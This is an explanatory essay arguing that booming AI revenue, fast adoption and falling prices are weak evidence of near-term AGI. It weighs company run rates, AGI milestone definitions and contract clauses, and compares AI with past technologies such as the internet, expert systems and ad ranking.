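# Why a real AI boom would not by itself show that AGI is near

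## What would it mean for an AI boom to validate short AGI timelines?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually all cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI might arrive, and a short timeline puts its arrival no more than a few years away.

Part of the popular case for short timelines comes from business news. AI companies' sales have grown rapidly. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had grown about tenfold a year for several years. The argument from such figures is that AGI is near because AI sells and spreads very fast.

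The argument from an AI boom to short AGI timelines uses sales of today's systems to predict the abilities of systems that may not exist yet. It therefore depends on a further claim, that AI could hardly sell this well unless it were approaching general ability. Most of the disagreement is about that claim. The argument is appealing because customers who pay month after month presumably get something for their money, and what they buy looks a lot like general-purpose thinking.

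### Real or speculative, near or far

People often confuse whether the boom is real with whether AGI is near. A boom is real, or substantive, to the extent that customers keep buying the product because it helps them, and speculative to the extent that people buy assets in the hope that prices will rise. A boom can be both, since a company with a useful product can have wildly overpriced shares. Either kind of boom can happen whether or not AGI is near.

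In a real boom with AGI near, companies would pay more each year because the models do more of their work, and the same growing ability would speed up the research behind the next models. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect something like this, forecasting that AI able to replace the world's best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their biggest single piece of evidence was an outside estimate of how much faster AI progress at Anthropic has become, rather than sales.

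A real boom is just as easy to imagine with AGI far off. Models become very good at a few things that firms buy in bulk, such as writing code or answering customers, and revenue climbs for years as the same abilities reach more offices. This spread of an existing capability, called *diffusion*, doesn't require the capability itself to improve. Meanwhile, some missing ability keeps AI from doing the rest of people's work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, is skeptical of most proposals for what that ability might be, because AI has overcome so many supposed limits in the past ten years. But in the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), he found two plausible: learning continually on the job, and learning from as little data as a person needs. He also doubted that automating AI research has to wait for either, and if he is right, this scenario is less likely than it looks.

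An AI bubble can also form when AGI is near. Investors might finance data centres against revenue that arrives years late or goes to somebody else. Competition might push the price of even very capable AI down towards the cost of running it, leaving little for shareholders. Share prices would then collapse while engineers at the surviving companies carried on to AGI. But frontier research needs enormous amounts of computing power, and a bad enough crash would cut off the funds for it. A speculative boom with AGI near is therefore most plausible if AGI is very close when the crash comes, or if at least one leading developer can fund its own research.

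Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, come closest to describing a speculative boom with no sign of AGI. They argue that AGI is a vague label that doesn't refer to any particular imminent technology, and that it helps executives collect billions in investment while avoiding accountability. Because they think the term has no definite meaning, they reject the question of when AGI will arrive instead of predicting a late date. Their point about incentives is a reason for caution whenever a chief executive offers a date, but it doesn't by itself show that the date is wrong, because people with a motive to exaggerate are sometimes right.

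Proving that the AI boom is real, or that it is a bubble, would not settle whether AGI is near. A real boom should still be some evidence that it is, because if AGI were close, we would expect useful AI and heavy sales before it arrived. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely such sales would be if AGI were not close.

An AI boom *validates* short AGI timelines only if it leaves no serious chance that the boom is real and AGI is still far off. It *supports* them if it makes them more probable, even slightly. It is merely *compatible with* them if the boom could be real and short timelines could also be correct. This last condition is very weak, and long timelines meet it too.

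Evidence that can support a forecast must also be able to count against it. Kokotajlo met that standard in December 2025, when he wrote that AI revenue growing fourfold or more during 2026 would be evidence for shorter timelines, and that growth of twofold or less would be evidence for longer ones. He and his colleagues give revenue some weight in their forecasts but do not treat it as decisive, partly because, as the AI Futures Project explains, nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to AGI.

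### What the forecasts are about

AGI is defined by what a system can do, whereas *transformative AI* is defined by whether it changes the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Forecasters do not always distinguish the two. The AI Futures Project lists Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast among predictions of AGI, then adds in a footnote that it technically concerned transformative AI. A system with AGI-level ability would change very little while it sat unused in a data centre, and a handful of narrow systems used in every workplace might change a great deal even if none of them were general. If anything, sales figures bear more directly on transformative AI, because revenue is itself an economic effect.

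A timeline is a probability distribution, not a single year. Eli Lifland's December 2025 timeline for the full automation of coding gave a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. He has shortened his forecasts a great deal since. Anyone who heard only "2032" would have missed both the real chance of an early date and the very long tail. The choice of milestone matters just as much. A 2023 survey of AI academics, cited by the AI Futures Project, produced very different median dates for two milestones that sound nearly the same: 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every task, and 2116 for every human occupation becoming fully automatable. Forecasts also come with conditions that readers tend to overlook. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project decided to forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which leaves out any chance that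 governments slow it down.

Since "AGI" covers so much, the group mostly avoids the word and forecasts a series of more exact milestones.

The earliest is the *Automated Coder*, which arrives when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's model, an AI passes this test if the project goes as fast with no human programmers and the AI using 5% of the company's computing power as it would with human programmers and no AI. An AI could pass with no skill at law or medicine, or even at deciding which programs are worth writing.

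That last skill is part of what AI researchers call research taste, which covers choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* matches the research taste of the best human researchers while using 1% of the company's computing power, and also meets the standard for an Automated Coder. Lifland and colleagues describe this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

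*Top-Expert-Dominating AI*, or TED-AI, matches or beats the leading human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work. To pass the test, a system must be able to fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. It need not automate them all at once, since there might not be enough computing power to run that many copies, but it must be able to automate any tenth of them using half of the country's AI computing power. The AI Futures Project uses TED-AI as its definition of AGI when it plots its own AGI forecasts over the years. This definition is somewhat stricter than the ordinary one because it compares the system with top experts rather than with capable people in general.

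TED-AI is the only one of these milestones that requires general ability. An Automated Coder and a Superhuman AI Researcher are achievements within one industry, and they matter for AGI because automated research might then quickly produce the remaining abilities. The group calls its model's translation from research ability to general ability very rough. This weakens the argument from sales, because a company could sell coding tools on a vast scale, and even replace its own programmers with them, while its AI was still far from general.

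Forecasters also need some way to express how much better one model is than another, because a single test stops being informative once models score near 100% on it. The research group Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for this purpose. It combines many tests, or benchmarks (41 by the count in Epoch AI's *Overview*), into one scale. The formula, from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, gives the score one should expect from a model of capability *C* on a benchmark of difficulty *D*:

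$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

Here *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The statistical fit estimates all of these quantities together from actual scores, so success on hard benchmarks counts for more. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by fixing two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, at 130 and 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Developers can inflate a result by training towards the tests, and no point on the scale marks AGI.

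### When the definition itself mentions money

Commercial success could by itself validate a claim about AGI if people defined AGI by commercial success. OpenAI's 2018 charter goes part of the way, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". But economic value only determines which work counts, and the standard is still performance. High revenue would not meet that standard, because customers pay for plenty of AI that helps people with their work without outperforming them at it. The definition also doesn't exclude physical work, so an AI could master every desk job and conceivably still fall short.

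OpenAI and Microsoft used that phrase as a contract term, though it makes a poor one. Under their 2019 agreement, OpenAI's board could cut off Microsoft's access to the company's technology if it determined that OpenAI had achieved AGI. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract uses the charter's definition, changed from plural to singular.

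Under a later agreement, from 2023, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion, the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. The Information, a technology news outlet, made the figure known in December 2024, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Willison (2026) quotes that report in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

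Retellings shortened this to "AGI means $100 billion in profit", which leaves out a lot. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* gives more detail, again from The Information. The 2023 deal added a category called "Sufficient AGI" to the existing clause. OpenAI's board had to determine, by a method Microsoft approved, that its AI was capable of generating the profits, but OpenAI did not need to have earned them. An earlier summary, The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, described actual returns as a requirement, but the wording Willison quotes suggests that the ability to generate them was enough. Microsoft's share of the total was $92 billion at the time. The threshold was therefore a running total that OpenAI owed to particular investors, and it seems unrelated to any estimate of what general intelligence is worth.

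The companies have since moved away from it. In October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue until the panel verified one. The announcement did not state a criterion for the panel to apply, in dollars or otherwise. In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that the payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison and the technology news site The Verge both take that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies.

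Suppose the profit test had survived and OpenAI had met it in cash. Ten million programmers paying $500 a month for a coding assistant would bring in $60 billion a year. If a third of that were profit, total profit would reach $100 billion in five years, even if the assistant only wrote software and never improved after its launch. A general system might never earn that much if rivals with equally good systems undercut its price or its owner kept it for internal research. Profit depends on prices, costs, competition and the number of customers as well as on what the AI can do, so a narrow product can still be very valuable.

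The Decoder reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, dismissed Altman's suggestion that AGI was within sight as hype, and argued that the real test would be world GDP growing by 10% a year. No coding assistant could bring that about by itself. But such growth would be evidence of transformative AI, which might come long after AGI or without it. A forecaster who waited for that growth would also learn the answer only once the transformation was under way.

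## What do revenue, adoption and falling prices measure?

Newspapers usually report an AI company's sales as a *run rate*, which is recent revenue, often one month's, scaled up to a year. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) combines the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic, which seem to make up most of the market for frontier models. The total was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in sales very rarely grow by over 100% a year, but OpenAI and Anthropic were both growing much faster.

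Combining the two companies' revenue also avoids counting a customer's switch from one to the other as growth. Anthropic's run rate went from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, but part of that rise came from taking market share from OpenAI, which it overtook.

Growth then slowed. Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion on October 31, according to the amended securities filing described in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* (Ehsan, 2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's expectations. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays those figures from the Wall Street Journal, which obtained them from anonymous sources. The two companies' combined run rate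 was therefore about $131 billion at the end of October.

| Period | Combined run rate at the end | Growth, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $6.5 billion | 3.1-fold |
| 2025 | $30 billion | 4.7-fold |
| January to July 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5-fold |
| August to October 2026 | about $131 billion | about 2.4-fold |

The last row is a rough calculation from rounded numbers, and three months is a short window. Anthropic's run rate rose by about 14% in October alone, a pace that would multiply it nearly fivefold in a year. Still, the slowdown is probably at least partly real. You and Bye had already noticed that the combined total nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again. Anthropic also warns investors in its filing that growth in its run rate will slow, possibly sharply.

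### How the companies count

Anthropic calculates its run rate like this:

$$\text{run rate} = 13 \times (\text{usage fees, last 28 days}) + 12 \times (\text{monthly subscription fees})$$

Thirteen 28-day periods make almost exactly a year. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its figure. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes a similar method, which adds income from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of usage. One busy month can quickly raise either company's figure. Nobody outside Anthropic has verified its figure, which can also include charges to customers who later turn out to have broken its usage policies.

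Revenue under standard accounting rules is a firmer measure than run rate. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter alone it took in $17 billion. The two measures agree quite well when they refer to the same months. Four quarters like the third would make about $68 billion, and the run rate rose from $65 billion at the end of July to about $71 billion at the end of September. The $81 billion run rate is well above $68 billion because it does not refer to those months.

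Comparing the two companies is harder. In September 2026 several news outlets reported a run rate of about $70 billion for OpenAI, and in October they cut it to $50 billion. The difference mainly reflected different ways of counting sales through cloud providers such as Amazon or Microsoft.

If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for one of Anthropic's AI services, Anthropic records the whole $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense, which is called gross reporting. For certain partner sales, OpenAI records only the part it keeps, which is called net reporting. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method, because investors wanted a direct comparison (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). Accounting rules allow both methods, depending on which company controls the relationship with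 the customer and is responsible for delivering the service.

Net reporting would lower Anthropic's revenue by only 6–10%, according to a source familiar with its finances cited in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). A separate Reuters analysis, carried in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, implies a similar reduction. Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of every dollar it earns through them, and those sales made up half of its 2025 revenue, so the partners' cut comes to about 8% of the total. Anthropic's $81 billion would shrink to between $73 billion and $76 billion, still far ahead of OpenAI. The combined series mixes a gross figure with a partly net one, so it is better for tracking growth than for judging the exact size of the market.

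### Work, share and price

Even a perfectly measured revenue figure mixes several quantities, only one of which has much to do with capability. A simple way to separate them is

$$R = W \times s \times p$$

where *R* is yearly revenue. *W* is the amount of paid work that AI could do acceptably if customers handed all of it over, measured in the hours a person would need. The share of that work customers actually hand over is *s*, and *p* is the price they pay for each hour's worth.

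AI revenue could grow tenfold without any improvement in the models' abilities. Suppose all AI progress stops, leaving models that could do 200 billion hours of work a year at $1 an hour. At first customers give them 2% of that work, and the industry earns $4 billion a year. Over the next few years firms rewrite their procedures, train their staff and settle their legal worries, and the share rises to 20%. The industry then earns $40 billion a year.

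Suppose instead that the models do improve. The work they can do quadruples to 800 billion hours, customers give them 10% of it instead of 2%, and competition halves the price to 50 cents an hour. Revenue is again $40 billion. An investor who saw only the sales figures could not tell this industry from the one whose models did not improve.

*W* is itself an imperfect measure of ability because it counts hours of work regardless of difficulty. A model that learns to process insurance claims reliably may add far more hours of paid work to *W* than one that learns to prove deep theorems.

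The frozen model is a thought experiment, and there is a good argument that no real company could stay in that position for long. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Anyone can download these models, so a company that stopped improving would soon face nearly free competition, and its price would collapse well before customers gave it ten times as much work. Sustained growth at the leading companies is therefore real evidence that their models have kept getting better. But it shows improvement over last year's models at things people buy, which is little evidence of how much they still lack for AGI. And if progress stopped everywhere at once, You and Bye think revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while as use of existing models spread.

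In practice the share and the amount of possible work tend to move together, so the size of a jump in sales is a poor guide to the size of the technical advance behind it. A programmer who has to check every line from an unreliable model may not bother using it, but may hand over whole projects once it makes somewhat fewer mistakes. You and Bye suggest that something like this happened in late 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, reached a critical threshold. They compare it with the launch of ChatGPT. OpenAI reportedly made $28 million in 2022 and reached a run rate of $1 billion in 2023, after the releases of ChatGPT and then GPT-4. The underlying technology had improved, but it had not become more than thirty times as capable.

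### What the accounts can separate

Anthropic's filing can be used to roughly separate the effects of price and quantity on revenue. Revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, after growing by 144% in the quarter before. Lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). If customers had bought the same amount without those reductions, revenue would have grown by about 52%. Price cuts therefore explain little of the slowdown, and usage must have grown more slowly too. The accounts do not show how much of the extra usage was work that older models could already have done.

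A single company's revenue also depends on how good its rivals are. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's weaker third quarter largely to the quality of its models relative to OpenAI's, and also notes claims that summer is a slow season. A few months later the positions had reversed, and the Wall Street Journal's sources partly blamed OpenAI's flat autumn on the poor reception of GPT-6.2. One early tester said he would not recommend it over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding.

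Yet while OpenAI's sales were flat, its GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to a November report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The model was only a few weeks old, so its effect on revenue may come later. Still, a forecaster who used OpenAI's revenue to gauge its technology that autumn would have wrongly concluded that progress had stalled.

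Revenue can also understate usefulness. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls revenue a favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest one to game. Thousands of firms are unlikely to keep paying for something useless. But he says price can differ from value, and will most likely be lower, because open models force prices down. He estimates that a programming task that would take a person an hour and cost $30 could be done by Anthropic's coding products for 30 cents. In that case, revenue is only 1% of what the customer would otherwise have paid. Low sales, like high ones, would then be weak evidence about how soon AGI will arrive.

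### How much of the money comes from coding

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached a run rate of $1 billion within six months of its 2025 launch and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Anthropic's announcements, which Willison (2026) collected, put the company's total at about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and above $30 billion by early April. The February total was between those figures, so Claude Code brought in about 8% to 28% of it.

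That range is probably a minimum for coding as a whole, because programmers also use Claude through chat and other companies' coding tools, and that money doesn't count as Claude Code revenue. The range also dates from February, before most of the 2026 surge. If You and Bye are right that coding agents drove the surge, coding's share has probably risen since, but a February minimum isn't enough to tell by how much.

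Sales of $81 billion spread evenly over law, medicine, engineering and management would suggest much more general ability than the same amount mostly from software.

### Using AI and using it a lot

Adoption surveys count people instead of dollars. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) uses a survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 to compare the adoption of generative AI with that of the PC and the internet, measuring each from its first mass-market product. People adopted generative AI at work about as fast as they had adopted the PC, and overall they adopted it faster than either the PC or the internet.

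An update, *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, found that about 55% of this age group used generative AI in August 2025, up about ten percentage points in a year. By comparison, about 20% of people used a PC three years after the IBM PC went on sale, and about 30% used the internet three years after it opened to commercial traffic.

The comparison makes AI's adoption look somewhat more impressive than it was, because an early PC cost thousands of dollars, while anyone with a phone or laptop could use ChatGPT for free. Cheap access built on older technologies explains part of the speed but has no bearing on how close AI is to general ability.

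An adoption rate also counts a person who asks for one recipe a month the same as an engineer who runs coding agents all day. In late 2024, Bick and colleagues estimated that generative AI assisted between 1% and 5% of all work hours, and that only 9% of workers used it every workday. By August 2025, more than half of adults used it, but workers used it for only 5.7% of all work hours, up from 4.1% the previous November.

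The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic more than quadrupled during 2025, while the share of American adults using generative AI in these surveys rose by only about a fifth over a year. New American users can't account for much of that revenue growth. The rest must have come from heavier use, more expensive products and customers abroad. Heavier use might mean that people were using better models for new tasks, or that they were bringing more of their old tasks to AI. Neither adoption surveys nor revenue figures can distinguish between these two explanations.

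Counts of business customers raise the same difficulty. The number paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year grew about twelvefold in the year to September 2026, from just over 950 to more than 11,900, and quarterly revenue also rose about twelvefold. Better models may account for some of this growth, even though the matching rises look like pure diffusion, with more firms each spending about the same amount. A firm that already used Claude joins the count when its spending passes $100,000, and it may have spent more because the models improved.

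### What gets cheaper

Falling prices seem closer to a technical measure, because researchers can hold ability constant. They choose a benchmark score and track the cost of running the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given score had been falling about 13-fold a year.

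The rate at which prices fall varies widely from case to case. In Epoch AI's own example, the price of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in under 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. At the average pace it would have fallen to about two-thirds of a cent, so this example is not typical. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reviews earlier estimates that vary just as widely. One study found that prices fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold a year on another. Another put the fall at between tenfold and a thousandfold a year, depending on the level of performance.

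Customers' bills do not fall 13-fold, because most customers move on to better models. Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push* cites an index on which the prices of leading American models fell by almost a quarter in the weeks after mid-July 2026. Some cuts were steeper. Gizmodo's *OpenAI reportedly just gave investors bad news on eventual profitability* reports that OpenAI cut the price of one model, Terra, by 80%. But Todd notes that the cost of renting AI chips, which had historically dropped about 30% a year, rose by 30% over four months in early 2026. An answer of fixed quality can keep getting cheaper while chips get more expensive, provided newer models need much less computation to produce it.

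A steep fall in the price of a fixed ability is strong evidence of technical progress in efficiency. By itself, though, it gives no direct information about tasks that no model can do, because there is no price to track until some model reaches the chosen score. Calculators became thousands of times cheaper without getting any closer to writing a novel. Similarly, if AI lacks some ability that AGI requires, a 13-fold fall in the cost of everything else does not supply it.

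There is a serious reply to this. Cheap computation lets people run many more agents and make many more attempts, and some tasks that look impossible are merely improbable. Suppose that a model solves a certain problem with probability *q* on each attempt and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

$$1 - (1 - q)^N$$

If *q* is 1%, ten attempts succeed about 10% of the time. After a 13-fold fall in price, the same budget buys 130 attempts, and the chance of success rises to about 73%. The user can now solve a problem that was previously impractical, even though the model has not changed. The capacity to run these extra attempts is growing too. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

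The strength of the reply depends on two conditions. First, *q* must be above zero, because if the model cannot do the task at all, all 130 attempts will fail. Copies of one model also tend to share its blind spots, so their attempts are not really independent and the gain is smaller than the formula implies. Second, somebody must be able to recognise the successful attempt. This is easy when a computer can check a proof or test a program, but much harder for a business strategy, where finding out which of 130 proposals was right might take years.

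## Have earlier technologies boomed without leading to general intelligence?

The internet and the smartphone spread quickly and made a few companies very rich, but people still did nearly all the thinking. Those who doubt that AGI is near often expect AI to follow the same course. Others reply that AI is already growing too fast for the comparison to hold.

### The internet and the smartphone

AI has spread faster than the internet, as the surveys by Bick and colleagues showed, and faster than smartphones, which had reached only 35% of American adults by 2011, four years after the first iPhone. But having a tool doesn't mean getting much out of it. The technology analyst Evans (2026) compares giving every employee Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to giving everyone a web browser in 1997 and telling them to be more productive.

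AI still brings in far less revenue than the internet and smartphones. In a May 2026 comment on Stefan Schubert's *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026), Josh You of Epoch AI put the yearly revenue of the leading internet and smartphone companies at about $1 trillion. This rough figure is believable, given that in 2024 Google made about $265 billion from advertising, Meta made about $160 billion from advertising, and Apple sold about $200 billion worth of iPhones in its financial year. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of about $131 billion, roughly an eighth of that $1 trillion.

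AI's sales are growing faster, though. *The Shape of The AI Economy* cites an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that generative AI revenue is growing three times as fast as revenue from the internet, mobile apps or cloud computing did. The estimate counts each customer's dollar only once. When a programmer pays $100 for the coding tool Cursor, about $60 goes to an AI developer, which pays about $30 of that to a cloud company. Adding up all three companies' sales would count that $100 as about $190 of AI revenue.

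Productivity, or output per hour of work, is a better guide than sales to how much an industry changes everyone else's work. American productivity began to grow faster at about the time the internet took off. Fernald, Thipphavong and Trehan (2007), in *Will fast productivity growth persist?*, found that it grew by about 1¼% a year for roughly two decades after the early 1970s, and then by about 3% a year from late 1995 to mid-2004. They also admitted that economists are poor at predicting when such trends will shift.

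Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) estimate in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* that productivity in American business grew 3¼% a year from 1995 to 2004, and that growth then slowed by more than 1¾ percentage points. They calculate that business output in 2015 would have been $3 trillion, or 24%, higher if the earlier pace had continued. The financial crisis cannot explain the change, because growth slowed before the recession began, as Fernald and Wang (2015) point out in *The Recent Rise and Fall of Rapid Productivity Growth*. Byrne and colleagues suggest that firms had used computers to reorganise the whole chain from factory to shop, cutting stock, waste and staff, and that they could only do this once.

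If productivity would otherwise have grown by 1½% a year, nine years of growth at 3¼% left it roughly 17% higher than it would have been. That gain was worth a lot of money, but it was far smaller than the gains from an industrial revolution, and growth did not stay fast. The internet may not have caused all of it. Equitable Growth's *Must-read*, a short commentary on the paper by Byrne and colleagues, argues that unusually strong demand probably accounted for 30% to 50% of the surge.

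The economist Robert Gordon, writing for the IMF (2016), compares the surge with earlier growth. Output per hour grew by 2.82% a year over the half-century from 1920 to 1970, and he argues that inventions since then have had a narrower scope. The difference is larger for total factor productivity growth, which is what remains after subtracting the effects of more equipment and better-educated workers. Gordon estimates that it was 1.89% a year from 1920 to 1970 and 1.03% from 1994 to 2004.

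Smartphones hardly show up in these statistics. They became common after 2007, and Gordon, in the IMF's magazine *Finance & Development* (2016), puts productivity growth at 0.5% a year over the six years to 2015. Byrne and colleagues found that measurement error does not explain the slowdown. The statistics did undercount information technology, but they had done so during the surge as well. America made more of its own computer hardware in those years, so correcting the error raises growth more during the surge than afterwards, which makes the slowdown slightly worse. Byrne and colleagues also argue that free services such as online search and maps mostly improve people's own time, as television did, which makes them valuable without making businesses more productive.

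An industry can therefore earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year while productivity in the wider economy barely changes. Both technologies were also incremental. They brought information to more people, faster and in more places, but people still had to decide what to do with it.

The dot-com crash did not make the internet a failure. In 2000 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said that people looking back from 2010 might see a once-in-a-century acceleration of innovation or just another speculative bubble. Both descriptions turned out to be partly right. The Nasdaq share index fell by almost 80% between March 2000 and October 2002, yet productivity kept growing quickly until 2004. Investors had paid far too much for internet companies, but the firms that used the internet still found it useful. Likewise, a crash in AI shares would be poor evidence that the models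 were useless.

### AI that made money from one skill

AI's own history is a better test than the smartphone's, because nobody built smartphones in the hope that they would think. In the discussion under Schubert's essay, Yarrow Bouchard challenged anyone to defend the claim that narrow AI cannot make a lot of money. That would be hard, because narrow AI has made a lot of money at least twice.

The first such boom came in the 1980s with *expert systems*, programs that apply rules engineers have written down after interviewing specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, began using one called XCON in 1980. Its customers ordered computers as long lists of parts, which often contained mistakes. XCON checked each order against rules such as "if the order includes this disk drive but no cable that fits it, add the cable", and worked out how the parts should go together.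 Estimates of the savings range from about $25 million to $40 million a year.

Digital's expert system XCON eventually had thousands of rules, all about configuring computers. To make it approve loans, Digital would have had to interview loan officers and start again. Other companies bought expert systems and an industry grew up to supply them, but Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* calls this a "brief flourishing" in a history whose main theme was disappointment. An "AI winter", a long period of low funding and little interest, ran through the 1990s and early 2000s. The same column describes a more recent skill that did not transfer. IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM then lost billions trying to build a healthcare business on it.

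XCON's savings were no sign that general intelligence was approaching. The collapse was also a poor guide to AI's commercial future, because AI soon became enormously valuable in online advertising.

A website has room for only a few advertisements, and advertisers usually pay when somebody clicks. In simplified form, the site ranks the candidates by

$$\text{expected income} = \text{bid} \times \text{probability of a click}$$

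Suppose a shoe shop bids $2 a click and a visitor has a 1% chance of clicking its advertisement, while a bicycle shop bids 60 cents and has a 5% chance. Each time a site shows them, the shoe advertisement is worth 2 cents and the bicycle advertisement 3 cents, so the lower bidder should win. A machine-learning system estimates these probabilities. Tiny improvements in its estimates are lucrative, because a company that shows a trillion advertisements a year gains $1 billion if better predictions earn it an extra tenth of a cent on each.

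Google and Meta's advertising income of about $425 billion in 2024 was more than three times the run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. Only part of that income can fairly be credited to AI, because advertisers were mainly paying to reach a huge audience and would have paid something even with much cruder ranking, whereas Anthropic's customers pay for the model's own work. But even a tenth of it would be more than $40 billion a year from a system that mainly predicted what people would click on.

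### AI as a "normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor have based a general account of AI on histories like these. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, groups AI with electricity and the internet. A "normal" technology in this sense can still have large effects, and in a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that AI was transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution. They claim that it will change the economy over decades, because people and institutions cannot adapt any faster.

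They divide the process into stages that run at different speeds. *Invention*, which can be very quick, produces new methods, such as the large language models (LLMs) behind ChatGPT and Claude. *Innovation* turns those methods into products, such as coding agents. *Adoption* happens when a person or firm decides to use a product, and *diffusion* may then require new habits, job descriptions and laws. Narayanan now describes the last stage as adaptation, in which whole industries reorganise, and he thinks it has barely begun even in software.

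Electricity is the main example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, the benefits hardly appeared in productivity figures. A steam-powered factory ran on one large engine, which drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners at first replaced the engine with an electric motor and gained little. They gained a great deal once they realised they could send electricity wherever they needed it, which let them arrange the factory around a production line. To do this, they had to redesign buildings and change how they hired and trained workers.

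Some of the delay comes from the risk of harm. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the test results partly reflected diagnoses doctors had already made. Mistakes like this give hospitals good reason to wait. Self-driving cars were also slow to develop because they had to be safe enough for each stage of testing before developers could collect the data to improve them. That took more than two decades, whereas the game-playing program AlphaZero needed only a few hours of practice against itself.

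An AI agent that succeeds at 70% of its tasks may do the same 70% correctly every time, in which case a firm can safely give it those tasks, or it may have a 30% chance of failing at any task. Most tests of agents do not distinguish the two. In his talk, Narayanan reports that his team measured leading models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply, but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. He also estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of a software engineer's work to begin with. If so, making them instant would make a project at most one and a half times as fast, however much the coding tools earned.

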